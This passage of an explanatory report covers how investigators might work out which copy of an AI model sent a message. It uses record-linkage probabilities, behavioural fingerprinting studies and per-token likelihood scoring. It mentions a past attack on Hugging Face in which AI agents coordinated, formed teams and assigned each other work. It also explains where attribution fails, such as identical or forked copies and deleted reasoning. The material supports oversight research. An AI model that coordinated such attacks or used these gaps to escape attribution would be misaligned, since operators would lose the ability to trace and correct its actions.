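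Eight ratings were enough to single out 99% of the records, even if two of the ratings were wrong and the dates were off by up to 14 days. For 68% of the records, two ratings with dates accurate to three days were enough. Without any clues, finding one record among 480,189 takes about 19 bits of information. With two ratings and their dates, the records that the program still could not single out needed only about 3 more bits.

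The program gave more weight to films that few subscribers had rated. In Narayanan and Shmatikov's example, knowing that someone bought *The Dedalus Book of French Horror* helps identify her much more than knowing that she bought a Harry Potter book. They had less evidence from outside the simulation. According to an editor's note in KDnuggets (2007), they tried the method on a few dozen users of the film website IMDb and found strong matches for two, both of whom had rated less popular films in an unusual way. The 99% figure applies to an investigator who already knows eight things about the right person, and most people may not reveal that much in public.

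Movements are similarly distinctive. De Montjoye and colleagues showed in 2013 that four points, each a place and a time, single out 95% of the people in mobile phone data, according to *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026). The figure depends on the population. In Shenzhen, China, four points singled out nearly 75%, and more points raised this only to about 80%, according to *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research*. The extra points may have added little because they often repeated places already included in the earlier ones.

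A larger population gives little protection against identification if its members differ enough from one another. *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* puts the risk at 22% or more, even when locations are known only to within about a square kilometre and an hour. The UN's Centre for Humanitarian Data treats a 5% risk as acceptable.

Results for devices also depend on whose data a study uses. In 2010 Eckersley collected details such as installed fonts and plug-ins from about 470,000 browsers, and more than 80% had a unique combination. Eight years later, Gómez-Boix and colleagues examined about two million of these combinations, called fingerprints, from a popular French website and found that only about a third were unique. Eckersley's visitors had come to a site that tested how identifiable their browsers were, so they probably had more technical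 knowledge and more unusual settings than average. Browser fingerprints also change, for instance when users install updates.

In all these studies, the researchers could count how many records fitted a set of clues. An investigator with only part of the data can't count every match, because a copy that looks unique in her sample may share those clues with copies outside it. *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2019) addressed this problem by fitting a statistical model of how attributes occur together and using it to estimate whether a particular person is unique in the whole population.

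In tests on 210 populations, the model scored a randomly chosen unique person higher than a randomly chosen non-unique one between 84% and 97% of the time, depending on the population. An estimated 99.98% of Americans would be correctly identified in any dataset using 15 demographic attributes. Because the model learns which attributes go together, it avoids counting overlapping clues as if they were independent. An operator with an incomplete set of transcripts could try something similar, but would need a sample that represented the missing runs.

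### Clues that may be wrong

In the example of the 1,200 copies, the true source has so far fitted every clue. In practice, a clock may be wrong, a reset may erase part of a transcript, or a customer may misremember a message. If each of four clues has a 90% chance of fitting the true source, and their errors are independent, the source fits all four only 66% of the time. An investigator who rules out every copy that doesn't fit all four clues will therefore rule out the true source about a third of the time.

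People who match official records have long had this problem, since a misspelt surname or a wrong birth date can hide the fact that two records describe the same person. Fellegi and Sunter set out the standard solution in *A Theory for Record Linkage* (1969), which Narayanan and Shmatikov list among the early papers on combining weak clues. For each item of comparison, the method uses two probabilities:

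- *m*, the chance that the item agrees when the two records really belong together;
- *u*, the chance that it agrees when they don't.

An agreement adds log₂(*m*/*u*) to the pair's score. A disagreement adds log₂((1 − *m*)/(1 − *u*)), which is negative when *m* is larger than *u*. If a clue always fits the true source, *m* is 1 and an agreement adds −log₂ *u*. This is almost the same as the bits defined earlier, because *u* is the fraction of innocent candidates that fit the clue.

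Here is how the method might work for a fraudulent e-mail and one of the company's 1,200 transcripts, with invented probabilities:

| Item | *m* | *u* | If it agrees | If it disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network address | 0.99 | 0.05 | +4.3 | −6.6 |
| Time, within two seconds | 0.95 | 0.10 | +3.2 | −4.2 |
| A rare detail in the e-mail also occurs in the transcript | 0.60 | 0.01 | +5.9 | −1.3 |

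A match on the rare detail is the strongest evidence for a copy, because few transcripts from other copies contain it. Its absence is the weakest evidence against a copy, because the transcript of the copy being sought may easily lack it, for example if a reset erased that part. A matching network address is weak evidence because many other copies share it, but a different address almost rules a copy out.

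A transcript that agrees on all three items scores about 13.5 bits. Before any comparison, the odds against a given transcript were 1,199 to 1, or 10.2 bits. Subtracting these leaves about 3.2 bits in its favour, which is odds of about 9 to 1, or a probability of 90%. If the time disagrees, the score falls to about 6 bits and the probability to 5%. The investigator would then want to check how reliable the two clocks were before dropping the transcript.

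Fellegi and Sunter use two thresholds. Pairs that score above the higher one count as links, pairs below the lower one count as non-links, and a person examines those in between. If every pair falls below the lower threshold, none of the candidates counts as a match. The thresholds depend on which mistake is worse. A company might suspend a copy on weak evidence if it could easily restart it, but it should require much stronger evidence before accusing the user who gave that copy its instructions.

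The accuracy of the results depends on the estimates of *m* and *u*. The company can estimate *u* by counting how often an item agrees across its innocent copies, but for *m* it needs pairs that it knows belong together. After the Hugging Face attack, the messages that Wijk and colleagues traced to an exact action would have provided such pairs. These pairs would probably have made the estimate of *m* too high, because messages from damaged transcripts are harder to trace and so less likely to be included. Adding the weights also assumes that the items are independent, so a data centre and its network addresses should count as one item.

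### When the source may be missing

A good score is less convincing if the source may not be on the list. Suppose the company with four clues thinks there is a one-in-five chance that an outsider sent the e-mail. It checks its 1,200 copies and finds exactly one match. This would happen 47% of the time if one of its copies sent the e-mail, and 35% of the time if an outsider did, because some innocent copy would happen to fit. The match therefore has about an 84% chance of being right, whereas the same result was conclusive in the closed-set case.

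Narayanan and Shmatikov tested whether their program could tell when the record it was searching for was missing. They gave it clues from a Netflix record and ran the search twice, first with the record in the data and then with it deleted. With high probability, the program found the record the first time and reported no match the second time. It accepted the best candidate only if its score exceeded the second-best by at least 1.5 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the scores varied), and coincidental matches rarely had so large a lead.

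Lermen, Swanson and colleagues studied the same problem using language models to do the matching. Earlier methods needed structured data such as ratings, but a language model can find clues in ordinary writing. In their system, a model first summarises what each account's posts reveal about its owner. A search then finds the accounts with the most similar summaries, and a model compares the best candidates in detail. The last step estimates the confidence in the match, and the system gives no match if that confidence is too low.

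They report recall, the share of identifiable people whom the system identifies correctly, and precision, the share of its guesses that are right. One test used 987 LinkedIn profiles whose owners also had accounts on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers. The researchers removed names and links from the Hacker News accounts and mixed them with others, making about 89,000 in all. At 99% precision, the system matched 45.1% of the profiles, compared with 0.1% for an adaptation of the Netflix method.

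Recall fell slowly as the number of candidate accounts grew. At 90% precision, it was 68.3% with 1,000 accounts and 55.2% with 89,000, even though identifying one account in the larger pool required 6.5 more bits of information. Extending the trend to a million accounts gives about 45%, but nobody has tested that.

Having more shared clues helped much more than having fewer candidates. In another test, Lermen and colleagues split the posts of 9,781 Reddit users between a general film forum and several specialised ones, then tried to match the halves using only opinions about films. At 90% precision, recall was 3.1% for people who had mentioned one film in both halves and 48.1% for those who had mentioned ten or more. They also gave 338 anonymised Hacker News profiles to an agent with web search. The agent identified 226 of the people correctly and 25 wrongly, and cost $1 to $4 per profile.

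The success rates may overstate how often people who are trying to hide would be identified. The LinkedIn test used people who had publicly linked their accounts, and they may have revealed more than others do. The models may also have seen some of the posts in training, though Lermen and colleagues point out that recall improved when the models reasoned for longer, which suggests that the models didn't rely only on memory.

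They also give a formula for the effect of missing sources. Let π be the fraction of searches in which the true source is among the candidates. When it is, the system finds it with probability *R* and names someone else with probability *W*. When it isn't, the system still names someone with probability *F*. Then

precision = π*R* / (π*R* + π*W* + (1 − π)*F*).

Suppose a method for matching messages to copies names the right copy for 50% of messages whose source is among the candidates (*R* = 0.5) and a wrong one for 2% (*W* = 0.02). When the source is missing, it still names a copy for 3% of messages (*F* = 0.03). If the source is always among the candidates, 96% of its guesses are right. That falls to 82% if the source is there a quarter of the time, which is roughly the share in OpenAI's first set of transcripts for messages about the attack. It falls to 63% at one time in ten and 14%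 at one in a hundred. The method compares messages equally well in every case, but in the last one most of its guesses are about messages whose source isn't among the candidates.

Lermen and colleagues conclude that their system could still reach at least 9% recall at 90% precision if only one search in 10,000 had a true match. That seems too strong, because the system would have to guess wrong in only about one in a million searches without a match, and they ran only about 5,000 such searches. Even if none of these had produced a confident wrong guess, the true rate could be as high as one in 1,700. At that rate, fewer than 2% of the guesses would be right.

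### Why copies are harder than people

In these studies, people revealed their identities through their jobs, home towns, opinions and tastes. Copies of one model share weights, so a clue that comes from those weights, such as a phrase the model often uses, fits every candidate. It gives −log₂ 1 = 0 bits of information about which copy it is, however distinctive it looks to an outsider.

Knowing which model wrote a message helps if the candidates run on more than one, but often not by much. Of the 1,196 transcripts that OpenAI selected for the last visit of the Hugging Face investigation, 1,074 came from its internal research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. Learning that the internal model had written a message would have removed only 122 candidates, giving 0.16 of the 10.2 bits needed to identify one transcript. Learning that GPT-5.6 Sol had written it would have given 3.3 bits. If every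 transcript was equally likely to be the source, learning the model would have given about half a bit on average.

Copies' contexts can also be nearly the same. Narayanan and Shmatikov could find people in the Netflix data because hardly any two records were alike, a property they call sparsity. The contexts of copies may not have this property. Wijk and colleagues report that in the Hugging Face attack, some agents called others with exactly the same task "exact duplicates" and formed teams with them. If three of 1,200 copies have each task, knowing a copy's task gives 8.6 bits, but the remaining 1.6 bits must come from something other than the instructions, because all three copies received the same ones.

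A theorem in Narayanan and Shmatikov's 2008 paper shows how much the similarity between candidates matters. Suppose every wrong candidate agrees with the source on at most a fraction *s* of its details, and the investigator knows *k* of the source's details, chosen at random. A wrong candidate then fits all *k* details with probability at most *s*ᵏ, so among *N* candidates, the expected number of wrong ones that fit is at most *Ns*ᵏ.

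If 1,200 other copies each agree with the source on at most half its details, 15 randomly chosen details bring the expected number of wrong copies that match on all of them below 0.05. If the copies can agree with the source on 99% of its details, it takes 1,004. Checking random details is then inefficient, because the copies share nearly all of them. An investigator would do better to look for the 1% that differ, such as the result of a search that only one copy made.

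An operator also controls how many copies there are, and can start another thousand in minutes. Sweeney could rely on a census because the US population barely changed during her study. If the new copies vary as much as the old ones, the investigator needs only one more bit of information when their number doubles. But if someone starts 100 copies with the source's own instructions, tools and notes, all of them fit every clue about how the source began, so only clues about what each copy did afterwards can tell them apart.

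It may also be impossible to list every candidate. If only one company serves a model, it can at least try to list every run, but nobody can do this for a model with public weights, because anyone with suitable hardware can start a copy without telling anyone.

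## What do behavioural fingerprints identify?

An investigator without logs may still learn something from an agent's habits, such as how long it waits before its first click or whether it runs the tests after every edit to a program. Researchers can use such habits to tell AI models apart with high accuracy, sometimes from only ten answers. But copies of one model share most of these habits, so a method that identifies the model almost every time may be no help in identifying the copy.

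*Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, calls an identifying pattern a fingerprint if it comes from the model's own characteristics, and a watermark if somebody put it there on purpose. It sorts existing methods by whether they identify a dataset, a model or a piece of generated content, none of which is a running copy of a model.

### From clicks to a classifier

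In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) asked whether a website could identify the model controlling a visitor's browser. They gave 14 models the same harness, which shows the model screenshots of each page and carries out its clicks and typing. Each model attempted the same 1,050 tasks, either answering questions on Wikipedia or finding products on Amazon. A small program in each page recorded a trace of each attempt, consisting of every click, scroll, key press and page change, timed to the millisecond.

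Because traces vary in length, the researchers summarised each one with the same 41 measurements, called features. Some features measure timing, such as the average gap between clicks. Others measure what the agent did, such as how far down the page it scrolled and what share of its clicks were on links.

The researchers then trained classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples which features go with which model. The best one built hundreds of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. For most of the task sets, the researchers used half the tasks for training and a quarter to adjust the settings, and kept the last quarter for the test.

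They scored each model by its F1, which combines the classifier's precision *P* and recall *R* for that model:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

Lugoloobi and colleagues highlight a score of "up to 96%", which is the F1 for one model, Seed-2.0-Lite, on one set of Wikipedia questions. The macro-F1, the average over all 14 models, was between 73% and 79%, depending on the set of tasks. Random guessing would give about 7%, so the fingerprints do help identify models, but the classifier still made many mistakes.

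The classifier did better when it had fewer models to choose from. On one set of Wikipedia questions, macro-F1 was 97% with two models and 78% with all 14. It also did better with more recorded events. Averaged over the four sets of tasks, macro-F1 was 27% after ten events and 72% after a hundred, close to the 75% it reached with complete traces.

### Provoking revealing behaviour

An investigator who can set an agent a task can prompt distinctive behaviour sooner than a website that can only watch and wait for it. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) designed such tasks in *Who Is Behind the Harness?* for customers who want to check that a company is supplying the model it advertises. Their method, LIDAR, gives a programming agent three pairs of small tasks. One pair tests whether the agent checks its work after an edit, another how it recovers from a temporary failure, and the third what it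 does when the written specification conflicts with the tests. The two tasks in a pair have the same goal but differ in one detail, such as an instruction.

Wang and colleagues tested 24 models from eight families in three harnesses and compared each result only with reference samples from the same harness. LIDAR identified the right model between 91.4% and 98.9% of the time, depending on the harness.

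The questions in Yan, Huang and Duan (2026), *CAPTA*, are much simpler. A website presents them as a check that the agent has to pass before it gets the data, but none has a right answer. When the researchers asked several models 20 times each to choose an African animal, GPT-5.6-Luna always chose the giraffe and Kimi-K2.6 always chose the lion. Claude-Sonnet-5 chose the elephant 18 times and the giraffe twice. The website compares an agent's answers with a table of such frequencies and picks the model most likely to have given them. With ten questions, CAPTA picked the right model from 25 in 99.0% of cases. With 30 answers, it was right 99.7% of the time for seven models in four agents.

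A company under attack cannot give the attacker's agent a task or read its messages. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) instead uses decoy services that seem to hold something worth stealing, such as a set of access keys. To get the keys, the agent has to state which model it uses and write some text, such as a record of a change to the system. If the stated name looks genuine, the method accepts it. Otherwise, it compares the wording of the text with samples from known models.

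With two such decoys, the method identified the right model out of 15 in 90% to 92% of cases. It used both writing style and what agents said about themselves, so these figures overstate how well style alone would identify a model if attackers lied. When the researchers told six models to give a false name, the stated names became unreliable, but the text still helped to identify the models.

### Recognising a product or a harness

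Pasquini and colleagues also identified the harness from side effects visible to the decoy service. Some harnesses replace passwords with a mask so that the model can't see them. If an agent tries to log in with the mask, its harness must be one of these. The service can also delay a reply to measure how long the harness waits, or check whether it makes several requests at once. Each observation rules out the harnesses that would have behaved differently. In a separate test with four harnesses, this method identified the right one in 92% of runs.

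*Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined what an eavesdropper on a user's Wi-Fi network could learn from encrypted traffic. The eavesdropper can't read the messages but can see each packet's timing, size and direction. The researchers divided each conversation into 1,800 time slices and counted the packets and bytes going each way in each slice. They then trained a neural network on these counts to tell apart 50 products. Each product was a GPT, a customised version of ChatGPT with its own instructions, files and tools.

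The network identified the GPT with a macro-F1 of 0.82 from the connection to ChatGPT alone, and 0.87 when the eavesdropper could also see the other websites that the browser contacted during the conversation. The researchers then guessed users' occupations from the GPTs they used. The right occupational group was among the top three guesses for 73.9% of simulated users in jobs where language models are most useful. But always guessing the three largest groups would have been right for 52% of these users, without any traffic data. For 49 real people who reported which agents they preferred, the top-three accuracy was 69.1%.

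| Study | What the method told apart | Evidence | Closed-set score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lugoloobi and colleagues | 14 models in one harness | Clicks, scrolling, typing and timing | 73–79% macro-F1 |
| Wang and colleagues | 24 models, separately in each of three harnesses | Behaviour in six programming jobs | 91–99% correct |
| Yan and colleagues | 25 models | Ten multiple-choice answers | 99% correct |
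| Pasquini and colleagues | 15 models | Stated names and written text | 90–92% correct |
| Pasquini and colleagues | Four harnesses | Masking, waiting times and order of requests | 92% correct |
| Zhang and colleagues | 50 customised versions of ChatGPT | Size and timing of encrypted packets | 82–87% macro-F1 |

None of these tests measured whether a classifier can tell apart copies with the same weights and harness. The test on GPTs comes closest, because many GPTs may run on the same model, although Zhang and colleagues don't say that all 50 did. But each class in that test is a product, so if a thousand people talk to one GPT at the same time, the classifier should give all thousand conversations the same label.

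A company that runs several products could still find this useful. If it has a thousand copies spread evenly over 50 products, identifying the product narrows the candidates to 20 copies.

### Did the classifier learn the source or the task?

A classifier uses whatever separates its training examples, which may not be what the researchers meant it to learn. If one model did all the shopping and another answered all the questions, a classifier could get a perfect score by noticing which website each agent had visited. Lugoloobi and colleagues avoided this by giving every model the same tasks. They also checked whether what the classifier had learned on one task still worked on another:

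| Training and test data | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Same set of tasks | 73–79% |
| Different tasks on the same website | 41–56% |
| Both sets of tasks from a website, tested on either | 71–81% |
| Different websites | 26–30% |

The fingerprints evidently depended heavily on the task. In the most extreme case, Qwen3.5-27B, the classifier's F1 was 91% on one set of Wikipedia questions and 97% on the other, but it fell to 2% or less when the classifier was trained on either set and tested on the other. The website, model and harness were the same for both sets, so the classifier must have relied on something particular to each batch of traces, perhaps the kind of question or the speed of the server at the time.

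Changing the harness reduced performance even more. Lugoloobi and colleagues ran six of the models in a second harness and trained a classifier on each harness separately. Macro-F1 was about 80% when a classifier was tested on the harness it was trained on, but between 10% and 21% on the other harness, where guessing gives 17%. Training on both harnesses recovered most of the lost performance. A website can therefore recognise a model in several harnesses, but it has to collect examples from each.

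Server speed is another possible shortcut. The most useful features in the browser study were timing measures, and a long pause before a click may reflect how a model works or only how busy its server was. Five of the 14 models ran on outside companies' servers and nine on the researchers' own machine. The study did not vary processor type or location, so it can't rule out an effect of server speed.

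In the study of GPTs, Zhang and colleagues wrote prompts to suit each GPT, because an e-mail assistant that answers a medical question behaves much like ordinary ChatGPT. With these prompts, the GPT for diagrams drew diagrams and the one for research papers read papers. The researchers gave similar GPTs identical prompts to make the test harder, but some of the classifier's success probably still came from recognising each GPT's task.

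The study also left out GPTs without special abilities, such as "Language Teacher Ms. Smith", and duplicates that used the same outside service. Among the GPTs it included, the classifier often confused those that only exchanged text. Copies of a customer-service agent are more alike than any of these, since they have the same instructions and tools and do the same kind of work.

Pasquini and colleagues tested their text classifier on harnesses or types of attack that were not in its training data, so its score is better evidence that it recognises the model. The services requested the same kind of document from every agent, which may have made the writing easier to compare.

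### When the classifier has never met the source

All the scores so far assume that the source is one of the known classes. To test the classifier on an open set, Lugoloobi and colleagues removed one model at a time from the training data and checked whether the classifier could recognise that model's traces as unfamiliar. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that the method rates a random trace from the unknown model as less familiar than a random trace from a known one. Guessing gives 0.5.

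Most models scored above 0.6, and the highest score was 0.84, for GPT-5.4 on one set of tasks. Seed-2.0-Lite was the easiest model to identify when the classifier had trained on it, but scored below 0.5 on three of the four sets when it was left out of training. On those three sets, the classifier rated Seed-2.0-Lite as more familiar than the models it had trained on. This can happen if a new model's behaviour closely resembles the typical behaviour of a model used in training.

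LIDAR did better, even though Wang and colleagues made the task harder by choosing unknown models from the same families as the known ones. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on known and unknown models, was about 80%, compared with 50% for guessing. If it makes both kinds of mistake equally often, it wrongly rejects about one in five known models and accepts about one in five unknown ones.

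Zhang and colleagues report that adding conversations with unknown GPTs lowered macro-F1 by one or two percentage points. But their data included 428 such conversations and 7,311 with the 50 GPTs they were monitoring, so only about one in 18 came from an unknown GPT. They also report that a third of visits to the 500 most popular GPTs went to GPTs outside the monitored group. An eavesdropper would therefore encounter unknown GPTs much more often than the classifier did in this test, and more of the classifier's confident answers would be wrong.

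An operator that tried to fingerprint individual copies would face an extreme version of this problem, because new runs start all day, while new models come out every few weeks. A classifier trained to recognise Monday's thousand runs would at best label Tuesday's runs as unknown, and at worst mistake them for Monday's.

### Why a good model fingerprint fails on copies

Pasquini and colleagues divide the causes of an agent's behaviour into two groups. The weights and the harness produce habits that persist across runs. The environment, the earlier context and the random choice of words make runs differ even when the weights and harness are the same. Only this second group can help identify a particular copy, though it is noise when identifying the model.

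They measure how revealing a request is by the total variation distance between the responses of different attackers. For two sources that give answer *a* with probabilities *p*(*a*) and *q*(*a*), this is

TV = ½ Σ |*p*(*a*) − *q*(*a*)|,

where the sum covers all possible answers. If the two sources are equally likely beforehand, the best possible method can tell them apart from one answer with probability (1 + TV)/2.

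If we treat the frequencies from the question about African animals as exact probabilities, GPT-5.6-Luna and Kimi-K2.6 never give the same answer, so the distance between them is 1 and one answer always tells them apart. The distance between GPT-5.6-Luna and Claude-Sonnet-5 is 0.9, so with one answer the best method is right 95% of the time. Two copies of Claude-Sonnet-5 with the same context have identical probabilities, so the distance between them is 0 and the best method is right half the time, no better than chance.

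Their answers may still differ by chance. One copy will answer "elephant" and the other "giraffe" 18% of the time, and a single copy asked twice in separate conversations would give different answers just as often.

Yan and colleagues look for questions that each model answers consistently but different models answer differently, which makes the questions especially bad at separating copies of one model. When they asked for a playing piece for a board game, all four models shown in the paper always chose the meeple, a small wooden figure. After they removed that option, each model switched almost entirely to a different piece. A more consistent choice identifies the model better but can reveal less about which copy made it.

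LIDAR has a different limitation. Each fingerprint combines the agent's behaviour in all six jobs, which are separate executions. That works for checking which model a company supplies, as long as the company uses the same model throughout. But an investigator looking for a copy usually has one run to examine, and can't strengthen the evidence by adding five others. Wang and colleagues also caution that matching behaviour doesn't prove that two models have the same weights.

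Training data would also be hard to get. Researchers can collect examples of a model's habits by running it thousands of times, but each run happens only once, and starting the model again creates a new instance. The only examples of run 512's behaviour come from run 512 itself, and an operator who has its transcript can usually search it for the action directly. An outsider such as the hotel might get more from the method, because it could compare Tuesday's behaviour with Monday's.

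### What could still separate copies

In two experiments, Lugoloobi and colleagues kept the weights and harness the same and changed something else, which is close to the conditions that matter for telling copies apart. However, the classifier's task was still to identify the model.

In one experiment, the researchers changed four models' instructions, telling them to begin with a single search, look at the results in order, and avoid returning to pages they had seen. A classifier trained on behaviour under the original instructions had a macro-F1 of 92% on that behaviour and 44% on the new behaviour. New training examples raised the 44% to 96%. The new instructions had changed the models' behaviour enough to mislead the classifier, so another classifier could probably learn to tell the two sets of instructions apart. That would separate copies with different instructions, but not a company's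 thousand support agents, which normally have the same ones.

In the other, they changed the software that runs the model, using two common serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, for the same three models. A classifier trained on one program scored 83% or 84% on the other, compared with 94% to 97% when trained on both. Part of what looks like a model's behaviour therefore depends on how its operator runs it. This might help tell apart two copies on different servers, but every copy on the same server would share the clue.

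Tools can leave clearer signs. In the traffic study, the GPTs that used unusual outside services were among the easiest to recognise. If only three of a company's copies can create images, traffic from image creation may narrow the search to those three. This clue appears only when a copy uses the tool, and at other times its traffic may look like any other copy's.

An agent's behaviour often shows its assigned task, which can be a strong clue to which copy it is if few copies have that task. Two copies that both handle refunds, however, could look like one agent. The transfer tests also suggest that a fingerprint learned on one task may not work on another, so a copy that handles refunds in the morning and complaints in the afternoon could look like two different agents.

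Memory and history are more promising because their effects can last. For example, a copy that once refunded the wrong order might save a note to check every order number twice. It would then do so in every later conversation, whatever the customer wanted. This habit would make a good fingerprint, as long as no other copy could read the note.

A long history could also affect an agent's pace. One of the 41 features in the browser study compares the gaps between actions in the first and second halves of a session, to detect agents that slow down as their context grows. A copy that has worked for six hours might be slower than one that started a minute ago. Its pace would then be a clue to its age, but many other copies may be the same age.

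Differences between copies are likely to be smaller than differences between models, and small differences take much more data to detect. Suppose two sources differ by *d* seconds in their average pause between clicks, while the individual pauses of each have a standard deviation of σ seconds. If the pauses are independent, an investigator who wants to tell the sources apart correctly 95% of the time needs about

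*n* = (3.3σ/*d*)²

pauses. If two models differ by two seconds and σ is also two seconds, 11 pauses are enough. If two copies differ by a tenth of a second, it takes more than 4,300.

Yan and colleagues found that the task an agent is working on shifts its preferences, although CAPTA could still identify the model. An investigator trying to find a particular copy would want questions that make this shift as large as possible. For example, an agent that had spent the morning booking hotels in Lisbon might be more likely to say "Lisbon" when asked to name any city. Because the answer would depend on the copy's context, she would need to know that context to interpret it.

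### Do identical agents grow apart?

Two copies that start with the same context soon diverge by chance. If they have a 95% chance of choosing the same action at each step while their histories match, the chance that their histories still match after 50 steps is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%.

A behavioural fingerprint requires a difference between copies that lasts, appears in new situations, and is larger than the variation within one copy's own behaviour. If one copy opens the second search result and the other opens the third, but this has no effect on anything they do an hour later, the difference doesn't give either copy a fingerprint.

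Interaction might create such differences by giving copies lasting roles. The agents that attacked Hugging Face offer some evidence of this. Two of them had the same task, but one started the main message board and the other later sent hundreds of assignments to the rest. Anyone who saw an unsigned message assigning work would have had reason to suspect that the second agent wrote it.

Assigning work would have been weak evidence of an agent's identity, because other agents also assigned work and a role can pass to another agent when a run ends. The investigators learned which agent had which role by reading transcripts, so they did not have to recognise agents from behaviour alone. This was also not a controlled experiment, because the agents had met different messages and obstacles, and those that shared a task may not all have run on the same model.

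A proper test would start, say, 20 copies from one saved state, give each a week of separate work, and then set them all the same new tasks. The classifier would be trained on some of these tasks and tested on others, so that it could not succeed by recognising the task. Some of the 20 copies should be left out of the training data, to check whether the classifier can detect when a response comes from a copy it was not trained on.

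The test would also need a second group of 20 copies that had not done the week's work. A classifier trained on all 20 should identify the right copy only 5% of the time. If it did much better, it would have to be using something other than history, such as the server each copy ran on or the hour when the researchers collected its traces.

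## Can a text be matched to the context that produced it?

Habits are weak evidence of which copy acted, because most of them come from the weights that all the copies share. The contexts differ, so an operator that has kept them can give the model each copy's context in turn and calculate how probable the text would have been as the next message. The context that makes the text most probable is the best match.

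An operator with complete transcripts can usually search them for the text. The test is useful when the search fails. After the Hugging Face attack, for example, investigators could not find the action behind a few messages, because a reset had erased it or the transcript ended too early. An operator can also use the test to check the records. If a harness has logged run B's e-mail under run A, the e-mail will probably still fit B's context better than A's.

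The evidence that this works for copies is indirect. It comes from arithmetic and from experiments that researchers did for other purposes, such as catching stolen instructions or checking that a company serves the model it advertises.

### Scoring each context

The probability of a message is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the weights *W*, the context and the tokens before it. A product of hundreds of small numbers is awkward to handle, so the investigator adds their logarithms instead. The score of context *c*ᵢ for a text with tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₙ is

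*S*ᵢ = ln *p*(*y*₁ | *W*, *c*ᵢ) + ln *p*(*y*₂ | *W*, *c*ᵢ, *y*₁) + … + ln *p*(*y*ₙ | *W*, *c*ᵢ, *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ₋₁).

The model processes the context and the text in one pass, without generating any text, and the software looks up the probability of each token in the text. If the natural logs of these probabilities add up to 8 more in one context than in another, the text is e⁸, or about 3,000, times as probable in the first.

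The whole test might cost only a few hundred dollars. If each of 1,200 contexts contains 50,000 tokens, the model has to read 60 million tokens. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, put the cost of generating text at a few dollars per million tokens, and reading text is faster than generating it.

*Inferring L1 Backgrounds from L2 English with LLM Token Probabilities* (2026) uses the same sum to infer the first language of a person who wrote an essay in English. It puts a sentence naming a possible first language before the essay, tries each language in turn, and picks the one that makes the essay most probable. The model's probabilities are only a rough guide to how a person chose the words. The calculation suits a copy's text better, because the sampling program drew the copy's tokens from these same probabilities.

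### How much text is enough?

Some tokens will favour a wrong context by chance, but on average the right one gains. Suppose that at some point in the text the model gives token *t* the probability *p*(*t*) in the right context and *q*(*t*) in a rival's. The right context's average gain at that point is

*D* = Σ *p*(*t*) ln(*p*(*t*)/*q*(*t*)),

where the sum covers all possible tokens. Statisticians call this the Kullback–Leibler divergence and measure it in nats, each worth about 1.44 bits. It is zero if the two contexts lead to the same probabilities and positive otherwise. If a reply begins with "Sorry" 60% of the time in the right context and 44% of the time in the rival's, and with "Thanks" in all other cases, *D* is about 0.05. If the rival's figure is 58%, *D* is a little under 0.001.

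After *n* tokens with the same average *D*, the right context leads that rival by about *nD*. To find out how large a lead is safe, suppose copy *i* wrote the text, and consider the ratio of a text's probability in the rival's context to its probability in copy *i*'s context. The average of this ratio over the texts copy *i* could have written is at most 1, because weighting each ratio by copy *i*'s probability leaves only the rival's probabilities, which add up to at most 1. Since the ratio is also never negative, it has at most a 1/*k* chance of reaching *k*.

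So an investigator with *N* candidates can name a copy only when its context makes the text at least *N*/*e* times as probable as every other context does. Each wrong context then has a chance of at most *e*/*N* of beating the right one by that much, and the total risk of naming a wrong copy is below *e*. The right context needs a lead of ln(*N*/*e*), which takes roughly

*n* = ln(*N*/*e*)/*D*

tokens. With 1,200 candidates and a 1% risk of error, the necessary lead is ln 120,000, or 11.7 nats.

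| *D* per token, in nats | Tokens for 1,200 candidates | Tokens for a million candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 | 37 |
| 0.05 | 234 | 368 |
| 0.001 | 11,700 | 18,400 |
| 0 (identical contexts) | Never enough | Never enough |

The investigator would need about 175 words, the length of an ordinary e-mail, at *D* = 0.05 and nearly 9,000 words at *D* = 0.001. The number of candidates matters much less, as it does for other clues.

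These are averages, and the lead will often still be too small at the stated length. The investigator then has to find more text or leave the copy unidentified. How much text she needs also depends on how similar the closest rival's context is. If somebody forked the true run shortly before it wrote the message, the two branches' contexts may be almost the same, and she will need much more text to separate them than to exclude the other 1,198 copies.

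A single word can supply most of the evidence. In the earlier example, the customer's nickname was 3,000 times as likely from one copy as from another, which gives 8 of the 11.7 nats. The investigator would need 160 ordinary tokens at *D* = 0.05 to get as much. A two-line message with a private detail may therefore be easier to trace than a long, polite one without any.

An operator can measure *D* for its own copies by taking messages whose authors it knows, scoring each in the right context and in the others, and dividing the average lead by the number of tokens. The messages that the Hugging Face investigators traced to an exact action would have been suitable. Karvonen and colleagues found that −ln *p* averaged between 0.27 and 0.51 nats per token in three small open models answering chat prompts, so a rival context with *D* = 0.05 would raise this average by between a tenth and a fifth.

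### Conditions for the test

The investigator needs the model's weights to run the full test. If the company in the e-mail case rents its model and the provider keeps the weights secret, only the provider can run it.

The investigator also needs the settings of the sampling program. Temperature controls how often it picks unlikely tokens, and many operators set a cutoff that excludes the least likely ones. An excluded token has a probability of zero, and a single zero rules out a context however well the rest of the text fits. But rounding differences between two computations can push a token across the cutoff. When Karvonen and colleagues recomputed honest outputs from one model, about one token in 2,000 fell on the wrong side of the cutoff. At that rate, a text of 1,000 tokens has a 39% chance of containing at least one such token, if these errors occur independently. The investigator should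 give such tokens a small probability instead of zero, or she will often exclude the context that produced the text.

Many models write out reasoning that the reader of the final message never sees. The message depends on that reasoning, so it belongs in the context. If the operator has deleted it, the probability of the message is an average over all the reasoning *r* that the copy might have written:

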